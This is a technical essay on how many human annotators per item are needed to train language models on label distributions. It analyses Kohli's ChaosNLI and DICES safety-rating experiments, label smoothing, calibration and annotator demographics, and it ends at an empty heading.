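In an appendix, Kadasi and Singh scored the same kinds of model against the majority label from all 100 annotators. Accuracy then changed little or not at all with N, apart from a few cases, so most of the rise in the main curves seems to have come from better test labels. The small dips probably mean little, because each test set had only about 150 pairs, which gives an accuracy of 75% a standard error of about 3.5 points.

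Kohli's results agree with the appendix. DeBERTa's accuracy was 76.9% with hard labels and 77.8% with soft labels from 100 annotators, a difference that was not statistically significant. All these models had already learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs to pick the most popular answer, so their accuracy had little room to improve. Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model predicts the share of annotators who chose each label, so predictions of 62/25/13 and 98/1/1 count as equally correct, although only one reflects the disagreement.

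Kadasi and Singh found that extra annotators changed how the models learned. They called a training pair easy if the model gave the correct label a high probability throughout training, and ambiguous if that probability kept changing. Going from one annotator to ten moved many pairs between categories, and more than 60% of the moves were from ambiguous to easy. Adding annotators beyond ten did not increase that proportion much.

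### Applying the thresholds to other data

Most projects have clearer items than ChaosNLI, so soft labels should help them less on average. Kohli divided the test pairs into three groups by entropy. Soft labels reduced KL divergence by 0.037 in the clearest group, from 0.158 to 0.121, and by 0.132 in the most contested group, from 0.299 to 0.167. On a dataset of mostly clear items, soft labels would improve the model less, and 90% of that smaller improvement might not justify the cost of ten annotators per item.

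The effect on entropy correlation is harder to predict. Ordinary data has many near-unanimous items and a minority of contested ones, so true entropies probably differ more between items than in ChaosNLI. Near-unanimous items also have little sampling noise. Both make entropy easier to measure with few annotators, so a model might need fewer than 20 per item to learn to separate clear items from contested ones. Ranking the contested items by entropy would be as hard as before. Nobody can check this with ChaosNLI, because Nie and colleagues left out the high-agreement items.

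To decide when to stop training, Kohli always used validation pairs labeled by all 100 annotators, an advantage that a real project would lack. Those labels took 46,700 answers, more than twice the 21,790 used for training at N = 10. Kohli warns that a project whose validation pairs also have only N annotators may capture less of the improvement. The loss may be small, since noise in the validation labels affects all versions of a model about equally and so shouldn't often change which one looks best. For the hard-label models, Kohli used majority votes to decide when to stop, so some of the improvement from hard labels to N = 3 may come from a better choice of stopping point.

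The curve also applies to one fixed set of 2,179 training pairs. With ten times as many pairs, a model could combine more answers about each kind of uncertainty, so it might need fewer annotators per item. Earlier training on inference may also affect how many are needed. When Kohli used DeBERTa without such training, its entropy correlation rose from 0.280 with hard labels to 0.497 with soft labels from 100 annotators. Kohli did no runs between these two settings, so the number of annotators this model needs is unknown.

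### Decoder-only language models

DeBERTa and RoBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text at once and are well suited to classification. Most chatbots use decoder-only models, which generate text piece by piece. Kohli did not test decoder-only models and lists them as future work. Two other studies from 2026 trained decoder-only models on label distributions and scored them on ChaosNLI, but neither varied the number of annotators per item.

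In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) trained models on 17,986 pairs from SNLI and MNLI with five labels each, after removing every premise that occurs in ChaosNLI. They tested the models on all 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs by measuring the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and reference label distributions. Before training, this distance was 0.371 for Qwen2.5-7B. Their method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a small correction to its internal state, reduced it to 0.198, and fine-tuning a small set of added weights reduced it to 0.184. The correction method also reduced the distance for Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.349 to 0.227) and Gemma-2-9B (from 0.368 to 0.206). Five labels per item were therefore enough for a large improvement, at least with this many items.

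In *SHALA-LLM* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues trained a relative of Qwen2.5-7B on ChaosNLI's distributions, which come from 100 annotators per item. The model wrote out a probability for each label and received a larger reward the closer these were to the human shares. The distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares fell from 0.375 to 0.181. When they instead rewarded the model for favouring the majority label, the distance rose to 0.477, even though accuracy improved from 60% to 70%.

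The best distances in the two studies, 0.184 with five annotators per item and 0.181 with 100, are almost the same. This might mean that many items with a few labels each can replace fewer items with many labels. But the teams used different training methods and ways of getting probabilities from the model, so the similarity could also be a coincidence.

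## Why does matching the distribution seem to need fewer annotators than ranking items by disagreement?

Five labels per item can be enough for a large improvement because of the way the usual loss treats noisy targets. That loss is cross-entropy. For a target t and a prediction p, it is

loss = −(t₁ ln p₁ + … + t_K ln p_K)

Each share of the target appears once, multiplied by a number that depends only on the prediction. The loss is therefore linear in the target, so the average loss over many noisy targets equals the loss against the average target. Suppose a model predicts 70/20/10 for the opening item, where people split 62/25/13. If one annotator labels the item, the loss is 0.36, 1.61 or 2.30, depending on the answer. Weighting these by 62/25/13 gives 0.92, which is exactly the loss against the full distribution. The expected loss is the same with three annotators or 100. (KL divergence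 as a training loss differs from cross-entropy only by the entropy of the target, which the model can't change.)

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves this for a single random label and shows that sampling makes each correction to the model noisier but still right on average. For this item, the added variance is 0.536, equal to the squared error of one annotator's answer, and it falls to 0.536/N with N annotators.

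The argument does not hold for a majority vote among many people, because the vote changes the average target from 62/25/13 to practically 100/0/0. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analysed a simple two-label model in *How many labelers do you have?* and found that majority-vote training makes the model more overconfident as more people vote. The hard labels in Kohli's experiments are votes among 100 people, so they are a very different starting point from N = 1.

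### How the noise averages out

With three labels on each of 50 similar sentence pairs, the typical error in the pooled share for "follows" drops from 28 percentage points to 4. More generally, the average loss over n items with N annotators each has a variance of

(B + W/N) / n

where B is the variance between items and W is the average variance between annotators of the same item. Adding annotators reduces only the second term, while adding items reduces both. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) credits Menon and co-authors with using this decomposition to explain why a model can learn well from another model's predicted probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) draws a further consequence from their work: the best teacher is the one with the best probability estimates, which needn't be the most accurate one. A vote among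 100 people is an extreme example, since it is very good at finding the most popular answer and says nothing about its share.

In the simplest case that Cheng and colleagues study, the error of a model trained on all the votes shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nN), where nN is the total number of votes, so doubling the annotators per item helps as much as doubling the items. This holds only if the model can represent how people label. When it can't, extra annotators eventually stop helping, because the remaining error comes from the model and the choice of items.

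The number of annotators at which an efficiency curve flattens should therefore depend on the number of items. *Capturing Label Distribution* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) trained a model on many single-label pairs, then on a small set of pairs with several labels each. With the total number of labels fixed, the results did not really change whether the second set had 5, 10 or 20 labels per pair.

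Averaging works less well when a model memorises its training items. If it learns that a particular pair got two votes for "follows" and one for neutral, it learns the sampling error along with the signal. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh saw signs of this when they trained an image classifier on one randomly drawn vote per image. The loss was 0.503 when they drew a new vote for every pass through the data and 0.669 when they kept each vote for 50 passes. Kohli trained models for only five passes and stopped at the best validation score, which limits memorisation. Longer training on the same pairs could make small values of N look worse.

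Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, with only 341 training pairs. The five original labels on these pairs had a KL divergence of 1.24 from the ChaosNLI distributions, mostly because this measure heavily penalizes labels with no votes. RoBERTa trained on the five-label distributions reached about 0.29 on new pairs, compared with 0.20 when it trained on 100 labels per pair. (The paper prints a third of these values. Its cross-entropy figures imply that it divided the divergence by the number of possible labels.) So the model came much closer to the ChaosNLI distributions than its training labels did, but using only five labels raised its divergence by 0.09, compared with 0.014 in Kohli's experiment with 2,179 pairs. Having fewer items probably explains part of this difference. Another part is that the five labels weren't a random sample,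 since Nie and colleagues had chosen pairs on which exactly three of the five agreed.

### Does KL divergence depend mainly on the most common label?

None of this explains why KL divergence should improve faster than entropy correlation, since both measure the same model trained on the same noisy labels. Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the probability of the most common label, which a few annotators can estimate well. Entropy also depends on the rarer labels, which take more annotators to estimate.

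The sampling formulas don't support the part about KL divergence. Label i contributes (1 − hᵢ)/(2N) to the expected divergence between the observed and true shares. For the 62/25/13 item, the most common label therefore accounts for 19% of the expected divergence, the middle one for 38% and the rarest for 43%. The largest share isn't unusually easy to estimate either. With three annotators, its typical error is 28 points, compared with 19 for the rarest label, although its error is smaller relative to the share itself.

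Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, chose the same direction of KL divergence as Kohli because it heavily penalizes near-zero probabilities on labels that some people chose. This penalty can have a strong effect. In Chen and colleagues' results, a uniform guess of 33/33/33 for every pair scored 0.364, far better than the 1.24 of the five original labels. The uniform guess contains no information about the most common label, so a measure dominated by that label would not have given it the better score. On total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in the shares, the five labels did better, with 0.295 against 0.350 for the uniform guess.

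A simpler objection is that Kohli found a similar gap between the two measures on the two-label safety data. With only two possible labels, the larger share determines the smaller one and therefore the entropy, so there are no rarer labels left to resolve.

A better explanation is that hard-label training makes a model too confident on nearly every item and also fails to teach it which items people disagree on. Both faults worsen KL divergence, but the general overconfidence barely affects entropy correlation, because lowering confidence everywhere leaves the ranking of items much the same. A model can also easily learn the right general level of confidence from few annotators per item, since all 2,179 items contribute to it. If this is right, label smoothing, which corrects only the general level, should achieve much of the gain in KL divergence and none of the gain in entropy correlation.

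### What label smoothing achieves

Label smoothing takes a share α of the target away from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all K labels. The hard label gets 1 − α + α/K and every other label gets α/K. With three labels and α = 0.3, the hard label always gets 80% and the other two get 10% each, whether 99 people agreed on the item or 45 did. Kohli trained DeBERTa with five values of α, using five model seeds for each.

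| Training target | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft labels, N = 100 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The best smoothing lowers KL divergence by 0.051, which is 57% of the 0.090 reduction that soft labels achieve. It does not improve entropy correlation, which stays between 0.446 and 0.489. Similarly, smoothing lowers RoBERTa's KL divergence from 0.356 to 0.192, which is 78% of the way to the 0.145 of soft labels, but entropy correlation stays between 0.351 and 0.366, compared with 0.615 for soft labels. For DeBERTa without earlier training on inference, smoothing achieves 70% of soft labels' reduction in KL divergence. Entropy correlation rises slightly,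 from 0.280 to at most 0.322, but it varies by about as much between seeds.

Models whose targets all had the same entropy can still reach a correlation of 0.49 because some pairs resemble examples of two different labels, and a classifier tends to be less sure about those whatever its targets. Strong smoothing seems to weaken this effect. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) studied systems that decline to answer when they are unsure. They found that smoothing lowers a model's top score more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which makes sure and unsure cases harder to tell apart. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's image data, smoothing improved KL divergence from 0.575 to 0.473 but lowered entropy correlation from 0.290 to 0.212.

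Zhang and colleagues had found much of this five years before Kohli. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, their RoBERTa model had a KL divergence of 0.80. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's scores by one number to make its predictions less confident, reduced the divergence to 0.32. Training on 1,000 pairs with ten labels each reduced it to 0.18. They also noticed that smoothed predictions can be implausible. People who hesitate over a pair usually hesitate between neutral and one of the other labels, and rarely between entailment and contradiction. On average, the less likely of entailment and contradiction got 3% of the human votes, 6% of the probability from the smoothed model, and 4% from the model trained on several labels per pair.

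Smoothing needs no extra labels for training, but someone has to choose its strength. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, shows that majority labels are a poor guide for this. On ChaosNLI, the temperature that best fitted the human distributions was roughly two to three and a half times the one that best fitted hard labels. For a small model on the SNLI part, switching from the hard-label temperature to the human-fitted one reduced the squared error from 0.184 to 0.140. Kohli saw the same problem with a temperature fitted to majority votes, which was about 1.05 and lowered the hard-label model's KL divergence only from 0.226 to 0.212. A project therefore needs a few items with unaggregated votes to set the strength. By the linearity argument, one vote per item would be sufficient, given enough items. The strength doesn't have to be exact either, since every α from 0.1 to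 0.3 gave DeBERTa a KL divergence between 0.175 and 0.182.

### Clear items and contested items

The effect of smoothing on KL divergence varies widely across the three groups into which Kohli sorted the test pairs by entropy.

| Training target | Clearest third | Middle third | Most contested third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
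| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft labels, N = 100 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

With α = 0.3, smoothing does slightly worse than hard labels on the clear items and much better on the contested ones. On the most contested third, it is statistically indistinguishable from soft labels. With α = 0.5, it beats soft labels on that third, by 0.143 to 0.167, but has more than twice their error on the clearest third.

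The targets explain the pattern. With α = 0.5, the target is about 67/17/17. Its KL divergence from a 62/25/13 item is only 0.02, compared with 0.32 from a 98/1/1 item. No single α suits both items, so a dataset's best α depends on its mix of clear and contested items. ChaosNLI has an unusually large share of contested items, so heavy smoothing should look better there than on ordinary data.

This is a serious argument against paying for many annotators if a project labels only contested items and needs only approximate shares. It doesn't hold if the model must also tell contested items from the rest.

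### Calibration and resolution

Kohli also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted and reference shares of each label and averages the total over items. An old decomposition splits it into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variance of the human shares

To compute the first two terms, Kohli grouped items by the probability that the model gave to a label. Calibration error compares the average prediction in each group with the average human share. If a model gives "follows" a 90% probability on a group of items where 70% of people chose it, the group contributes 0.2², or 0.04, weighted by its size. Resolution measures how far the human shares in the different groups are from the overall average. A model that made the same prediction for every item would have a resolution of zero, however well calibrated it was, because all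 the items would be in one group. The third term depends only on the human labels and is 0.247 here.

| Training target | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.033 | 0.160 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.161 |
| Soft labels, N = 100 | 0.005 | 0.171 |

Soft labels improve calibration and resolution by 0.039 in total, of which 0.028 is calibration. Smoothing achieves three quarters of the calibration gain and a tenth of the resolution gain. This is consistent with the idea that soft labels improve such measures mostly by giving the model a better general level of confidence.

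Kohli goes too far in treating resolution as the same thing that entropy correlation captures, because resolution also rewards a model for predicting which label is most popular. For example, if two items split 90/5/5 and 5/5/90 and a model predicts 80/10/10 and 10/10/80, its resolution is perfect, yet its two predictions have the same entropy. This is why the hard-label model already has a resolution of 0.160 and why soft labels add so little to resolution, even though they raise entropy correlation by a third.

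### What happens when smoothing is the starting point?

Three annotators achieve 81% of the improvement in KL divergence when hard labels count as 0%. But smoothing achieves 57% with no additional annotators, so most of the 81% doesn't require them. We can isolate what the annotators contribute by counting the best smoothing score as 0% instead.

Kohli doesn't report the KL divergence percentages below. These percentages combine the smoothing scores with the efficiency-curve scores, which come from separate runs with slightly different results (the hard-label KL divergence was 0.226 in one and 0.232 in the other). For DeBERTa with three annotators, the calculation is (0.175 − 0.154) / (0.175 − 0.135), or 53%.

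| N | DeBERTa, KL divergence | DeBERTa, entropy correlation | RoBERTa, KL divergence | RoBERTa, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 51% | 37% | 54% |
| 5 | 65% | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 78% | 74% | 69% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 82% | 78% |
| 50 | 95% | 98% | 92% | 98% |

The entropy correlation columns still start from hard labels, but starting from smoothing would change them by at most about two points. For DeBERTa, the 30-point gap between the two measures at N = 3 shrinks to two points, and both now pass 90% somewhere between 20 and 50 annotators. For RoBERTa, KL divergence is behind entropy correlation at N = 3, ahead at 10 and 20, and behind again at 50.

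These figures are rough. The smoothing score of 0.175 has a standard error of about 0.009 across seeds, and moving it by one standard error either way changes the 53% to as little as 39% or as much as 61%. Kohli's smoothing also started from the votes of 100 people, and nobody has tested how well it works with the votes of three or five. Nor is 0.175 the lowest score without soft training labels. Kohli reached 0.161 by adding a temperature fitted to the validation distributions, and if that score is set as 0%, three annotators achieve only 27% and ten achieve 65%. That comparison understates the benefit of soft labels, because the same adjustment also improves the soft-label score, from 0.135 to 0.127.

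The recalculation undermines the claim that matching the distribution inherently takes fewer annotators than ranking items by disagreement. It also weakens the advice that ten annotators are enough for a good match, at least for a project willing to use smoothing. Kohli's significance tests don't resolve this, because they compare percentages that are all measured from a hard-label baseline. The raw scores don't change, however, so a project that now trains on hard labels can still expect most of the possible drop in KL divergence from three annotators per item. The results also still favor soft labels over smoothing, most clearly for entropy correlation, which smoothing does not improve.

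### Is there still a real difference?

Comparing each score only with its value at N = 100 avoids having to choose a starting point. In theory, the gaps for KL divergence and correlation should shrink at similar rates, because small prediction errors raise KL divergence in proportion to their variance and, by the attenuation formula, lower correlation in roughly the same way.

For DeBERTa, the distances in KL divergence and entropy correlation shrink at about the same rate. Both roughly halve between three annotators and ten, from 0.019 to 0.009 for KL divergence and from 0.083 to 0.044 for entropy correlation, and by 20 annotators both have fallen by about three quarters. For RoBERTa, the distance in KL divergence also halves between three annotators and ten, from 0.031 to 0.015, but the distance in entropy correlation only falls from 0.125 to 0.105. The RoBERTa curve comes from a single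 model seed, and some DeBERTa seeds also stalled between five and ten annotators, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Kohli argues that the difference is real because entropy is hard to estimate from few votes. The entropy of the sampled labels correlates with the entropy of all 100 answers at 0.44 for three annotators, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for 20. The sampled labels are therefore a noisy guide to disagreement, but the same noise affects KL divergence, and a correlation can't be compared directly with a divergence.

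The better evidence comes from Kohli's test of Dirichlet smoothing, which adds a small imaginary count to every label and, unlike label smoothing, keeps the differences between items. With ten annotators and a third of a vote added per label, DeBERTa's KL divergence was 0.137, almost the same as the 0.136 with 100 annotators. Its entropy correlation was 0.617, against 0.640 with 100. Training with ten annotators therefore gave 99% of the improvement over hard labels in KL divergence that 100 gave, but only 87% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Measuring the KL improvement from label smoothing instead lowers the 99% only to about 97%, so the choice of baseline can't explain the gap here.

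The same test is less conclusive with three annotators. Adding the fractional votes narrowed the gap from 27 points to 15 when improvement is measured from hard labels. When it is measured from label smoothing, KL divergence achieves only about 41% of its improvement, compared with roughly 63% for entropy correlation.

Plausibly, zeros in the training targets account for much of the remaining error in KL divergence at ten annotators, and adding a small amount to the counts corrects this. The addition can't show which of two items with identical votes is more contested, so ranking still needs more answers. But this test used only one model seed and five draws of annotators, so the ten-point difference at N = 10 is much less certain than the 30-point gap at N = 3 first appeared.

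Training on one random vote per item (N = 1) would help to separate these explanations. If the gap comes mostly from general overconfidence, a model trained this way should have a much lower KL divergence than one trained on the majority vote of 100 people. Kohli's curve starts at N = 3, so it doesn't test this prediction.

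## How does the curve look for content safety?

Kohli repeated the experiment on DICES-990, the larger part of the DICES safety dataset, to see whether the two measures also improve at different rates outside language inference. They do on the percentage scale, but the safety experiment is much smaller and lacks the label-smoothing test that accounted for most of the difference in language inference.

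### What the annotators judged

Aroyo and colleagues took the DICES conversations from a collection of about 8,000. Each has at most five turns, and all are attempts to provoke a chatbot. Even so, experts rated more than 40% of the conversations in DICES-350, the smaller part of the dataset, as benign, and most of those were banter. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) points out that a refusal to help with a harmful request should count as safe, because annotators judge only the last reply.

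Annotators answered a list of 24 questions for DICES-990 and 16 for DICES-350, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Aroyo and colleagues combined each annotator's answers into one overall rating. The rating is unsafe if any answer is "yes", unsure if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe if every answer is "no".

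This rule makes the overall rating sensitive to mistakes. If an annotator had a 1% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each of 24 questions, and the mistakes were independent, they would rate 21% of safe replies as unsafe. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) looked at 19 people who rated the 990 conversations twice, four months apart. Eleven of them gave a different answer at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Some may have changed their minds, but it is very unlikely that anyone did so thousands of times.

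### Who are the N annotators?

For DICES-990, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 173 people, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, with similar numbers of men and women. Each rated only some of the conversations. For DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The team aimed for equal numbers in twelve groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. After they removed 19 people for poor work, 104 remained, including 49 from Generation Z. This design includes enough people from small groups to study them, but the panel's average rating does not represent the view of the American public.

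Which annotators rate an item can matter more than how many do. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 104 annotators, 61 rated the reply unsafe, 35 rated it safe and 8 were unsure. The share who rated it unsafe was 70% among the 23 Black annotators and 36% among the 25 White annotators.

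Suppose these percentages hold in general and a project wants the view of a population split equally between the two groups, whose ratings would be 53% unsafe. A random sample of ten people from that population would typically miss that figure by 16 points. A thousand White annotators would miss it by 17, and adding another thousand wouldn't help. Readers can therefore learn little about a dataset's accuracy from the number of annotators per item unless they also know which population the annotators come from.

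Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and the general pattern is weaker. Across all 1,340 conversations in DICES, they found no clear difference between most racial groups after holding other characteristics constant. They found differences for some combinations of characteristics. For example, East Asian women were less likely than White men to rate a reply unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to give a rating other than safe. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) calls the demographic signal in the DICES ratings weak. It also reports low overall agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

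So most of the disagreement is probably between individuals, not groups. This is true even of the lynching example. If the ten people included exactly five from each group, their typical error would fall only from 16 points to 15, because members of the same group still disagree with each other. Balanced recruitment mainly guards against a lopsided panel and doesn't much reduce the number of annotators needed.

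Location and time matter too. In the second round of ratings, annotators in the United States agreed with one another more than annotators in India did, so a US-only panel might have shown less disagreement. Homan and colleagues found the largest differences between rounds of data collection. DICES-990 merges two rounds, with mostly different people in each.

On 34% of the DICES-350 conversations, the expert label differed from the annotators' majority vote, nearly always because the expert saw a danger that the majority did not. A model trained on the DICES label distributions learns to predict how the annotators would react, which may be far from what a company's safety policy requires.

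### From 3 to 58 annotators

Kohli trained DeBERTa-v3-base on DICES-990 with two labels, safe and unsafe. Every conversation has at least 58 usable ratings, so the curve stops at 58. The table gives the average ± standard deviation over five draws of annotators.

| N | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.323 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.082 ± 0.009 | 0.645 ± 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.073 ± 0.004 | 0.669 ± 0.041 |
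| 10 | 0.065 ± 0.008 | 0.715 ± 0.033 |
| 20 | 0.061 ± 0.003 | 0.736 ± 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.058 ± 0.003 | 0.747 ± 0.021 |
| 58 | 0.054 (one run) | 0.771 (one run) |

The clearest improvement comes from replacing hard labels with soft labels from three annotators, which cuts the KL divergence to a quarter of its hard-label value and raises entropy correlation by 0.205, nearly five times the standard deviation between draws. As in language inference, the model's predicted entropy at N = 3 is also better than that of its training labels. The entropy of three sampled ratings correlates at only 0.40 with the entropy of all the ratings, while the model's predictions correlate at 0.645 on conversations it has not seen.

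The next table puts the percentages of improvement captured beside those for DeBERTa on ChaosNLI.

| N | KL divergence, DICES-990 | KL divergence, ChaosNLI | Entropy correlation, DICES-990 | Entropy correlation, ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 81% | 62% | 51% |
| 5 | 93% | 85% | 69% | 62% |
| 10 | 96% | 91% | 83% | 74% |
| 20 | 97% | 94% | 90% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

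At N = 3, KL divergence is 28 percentage points ahead of entropy correlation on DICES and 30 points ahead on ChaosNLI. Both measures seem to rise faster at first on DICES, the safety dataset, which suggests that safety labels need fewer annotators.

In raw scores, though, the DICES model is further from its final performance than the ChaosNLI model. With three annotators, its KL divergence is 0.028 above its final value, compared with 0.019 for ChaosNLI, and its entropy correlation is 0.126 below, compared with 0.083. With ten annotators, it is still further away on both measures. Its percentages of the total improvement are higher only because it started so poorly with hard labels, as RoBERTa did. Its KL divergence improves by 0.269 in total, compared with 0.097 for ChaosNLI.

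The safety labels are no less noisy than the ChaosNLI labels. On DICES-990, the entropy of ratings sampled from 3, 10 and 20 annotators correlates with the entropy of all the ratings at 0.40, 0.71 and 0.86. The corresponding values for ChaosNLI are 0.44, 0.74 and 0.85, so a small sample of annotators identifies contested items about equally well in both tasks.

### Is the rise at the end real?

On DICES, entropy correlation achieves 93% of its total improvement by N = 50. The last step adds the remaining 7%, but this is weak evidence that 50 annotators are too few. The gain is 0.024, while the standard deviation between draws at N = 50 is 0.021, and the final score comes from a single run. Even if the extra annotators had no effect, a single run would land that far above the average of five others about one time in seven.

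Kohli says the last run used the full pool, which has up to 75 people for some conversations, so the increase may be somewhat larger than from 50 to 58 annotators. That probably makes little difference, since going from 50 to 100 annotators on ChaosNLI raised entropy correlation by only 0.004.

The uncertainty affects every percentage in the column, because the final score defines 100%. If the final score were one standard deviation lower, at 0.750, ten annotators would capture 89% of the improvement, 20 would capture 95% and 50 would capture 99%. If it were one standard deviation higher, at 0.792, they would capture 78%, 84% and 87%. The number of annotators needed for 90% could therefore be just over ten or more than 50. The hard-label score, which defines 0%, is also uncertain, because Kohli gives no spread for it and used only one model seed. The problem is milder for KL divergence, because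 although its last step is also little more than a standard deviation, it had passed 90% long before.

### What happened to "unsure"?

DICES has three overall ratings, but Kohli's experiment has two. Judging by the counts, Kohli seems to have dropped the "unsure" ratings. All 123 annotators rated all 350 conversations in DICES-350, yet Kohli describes that dataset as 94% complete, with 104 to 123 ratings per conversation. The missing 6% matches the share of "unsure" ratings that Aroyo and colleagues report. Kohli seems to have done the same with DICES-990. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) lists 72,103 ratings from 172 annotators, which is 42% of the possible annotator-conversation pairs, while Kohli reports 40%.

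These counts also imply that Kohli kept the ratings of the raters Aroyo and colleagues had flagged as unreliable, 13 in DICES-990 and 19 in DICES-350. Some had given every conversation the same rating. Their votes are in both the training labels and the reference distributions.

Other work treats "unsure" differently. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study of how many annotators a test set needs, models DICES-350 with three labels. *GRASP* (2023), a method for finding groups of annotators who share a perspective, and *SimBench* also keep all three. Homan and colleagues place "unsure" halfway between safe and unsafe. *Annotation alignment* (2024), which compares language models' judgements with people's, uses the fraction of annotators who rated a conversation unsafe, so it does not count "unsure" separately.

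Keeping or dropping the "unsure" ratings changes what counts as disagreement. With three labels, the lynching conversation splits 59/34/8 and has an entropy of 1.26 bits. Without the eight "unsure" ratings, it splits 64/36 and has an entropy of 0.95 bits. Dropping them removes the annotators' most direct expression of doubt. It probably also makes the curve rise sooner, because small samples often miss rare answers. If 6% of people would answer "unsure", a sample of ten annotators will include none of them more than half the time, and a sample of 20 will include none 29% of the time. Nobody has published the three-label curve needed to measure how much difference this makes.

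### Six differences between the experiments

Kohli calls the safety experiment exploratory and lists six ways it differs from the ChaosNLI experiment: task, number of labels, number of items, annotator pool size, the model's earlier training and label balance. These differences don't all shift the curve in the same direction.

Earlier training probably affects the percentages most. Unlike the main ChaosNLI model, the DICES model had no earlier training on its task. On ChaosNLI, removing the earlier training doubled the improvement in KL divergence from hard labels to soft labels, from 0.090 to 0.179. The lack of earlier training may also explain much of the large improvement on DICES, and therefore the high percentages at small N.

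The number of items should have the opposite effect. If Kohli split the data in the same proportions as before, the model trained on about 693 conversations, a third as many as there were sentence pairs, so it should have needed more annotators per conversation. This could be why its raw scores at N = 3 are further from their final values. The test set would have only about 149 conversations, so a correlation of 0.77 would have a standard error of about 0.03.

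Having two labels instead of three halves the expected sampling error in KL divergence, from 1/N to 1/(2N). Kohli suggests that this explains the quick gain in KL divergence, since the larger share is even easier to estimate with only two labels. This may contribute, but the model with two labels was not closer to its final score in raw distance. Kohli also attributes the lack of a flat stretch between five and ten annotators to the simpler label set, although only some of the ChaosNLI seeds had such a stretch.

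A smaller pool makes the later percentages look better. Fifty annotators are most of the DICES pool but only half of the ChaosNLI pool, so a model trained on 50 has less left to gain on DICES before it reaches 100%. There is no way to tell from DICES-990 whether ratings from another 40 people would have improved the model further.

Kohli reports that the majority vote is "unsafe" for 83.5% of the conversations. This is hard to reconcile with Homan and colleagues' estimate that members of most racial and ethnic groups have less than a 12.5% chance of rating a conversation unsafe. Kohli may have swapped the two labels, but this would not change the scores, because neither KL divergence nor entropy depends on what the labels are called.

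The label imbalance makes the ranking easier to learn. When most annotators choose the same label on almost every conversation, disagreement rises with the share who choose the other label. A model that predicts this share therefore also learns which conversations people disagree on. In language inference, annotators can be split between any two of three labels, so the model has more to learn. This may partly explain why entropy correlation reaches 0.771 on DICES but only 0.652 on ChaosNLI.

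The task itself is the remaining factor, but the experiment can't isolate its effect. Kohli also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise the sampling errors in its labels. A fairer comparison would use the same number of items, labels and annotators for both tasks and start from a model trained on neither.

Unlike ChaosNLI, DICES records who gave each rating, which makes it possible to test the effect of keeping the same annotators throughout. Every annotator in DICES-350 rated every conversation, so researchers could draw ten people and use only their ratings, as a small project would. If individual habits matter as much as the low agreement suggests, the curve for a fixed group should rise more slowly than one that draws new people for each conversation.

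### The missing label-smoothing control

Kohli did not try label smoothing on DICES, so the 28-point gap there could come mostly from the choice of starting point, as DeBERTa's gap at N = 3 did in language inference.

On ChaosNLI, smoothing gave DeBERTa without earlier training 70% of the reduction in KL divergence that soft labels gave. Roughly estimated, the same share on DICES would lower KL divergence from 0.323 to about 0.135. From that starting point, three annotators would capture 65% of the remaining improvement, ten would capture 86% and 20 would capture 91%. The corresponding figures for entropy correlation are 62%, 83% and 90%, so the two measures would improve at nearly the same rate.

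Smoothing might do even better on safety labels. The statistical model that Pandita and colleagues fitted to DICES-350 implies an average split of about 65/35, excluding "unsure" ratings. Under that model, predicting 65/35 for every conversation without reading any would give a KL divergence of about 0.06. Kohli's model scored 0.054 on DICES-990 with everyone's ratings. The two parts of DICES contain different conversations, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a low KL divergence on such data is weak evidence that a model can tell conversations apart. The entropy correlation is better evidence, because a constant prediction can't produce one.

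### Other studies

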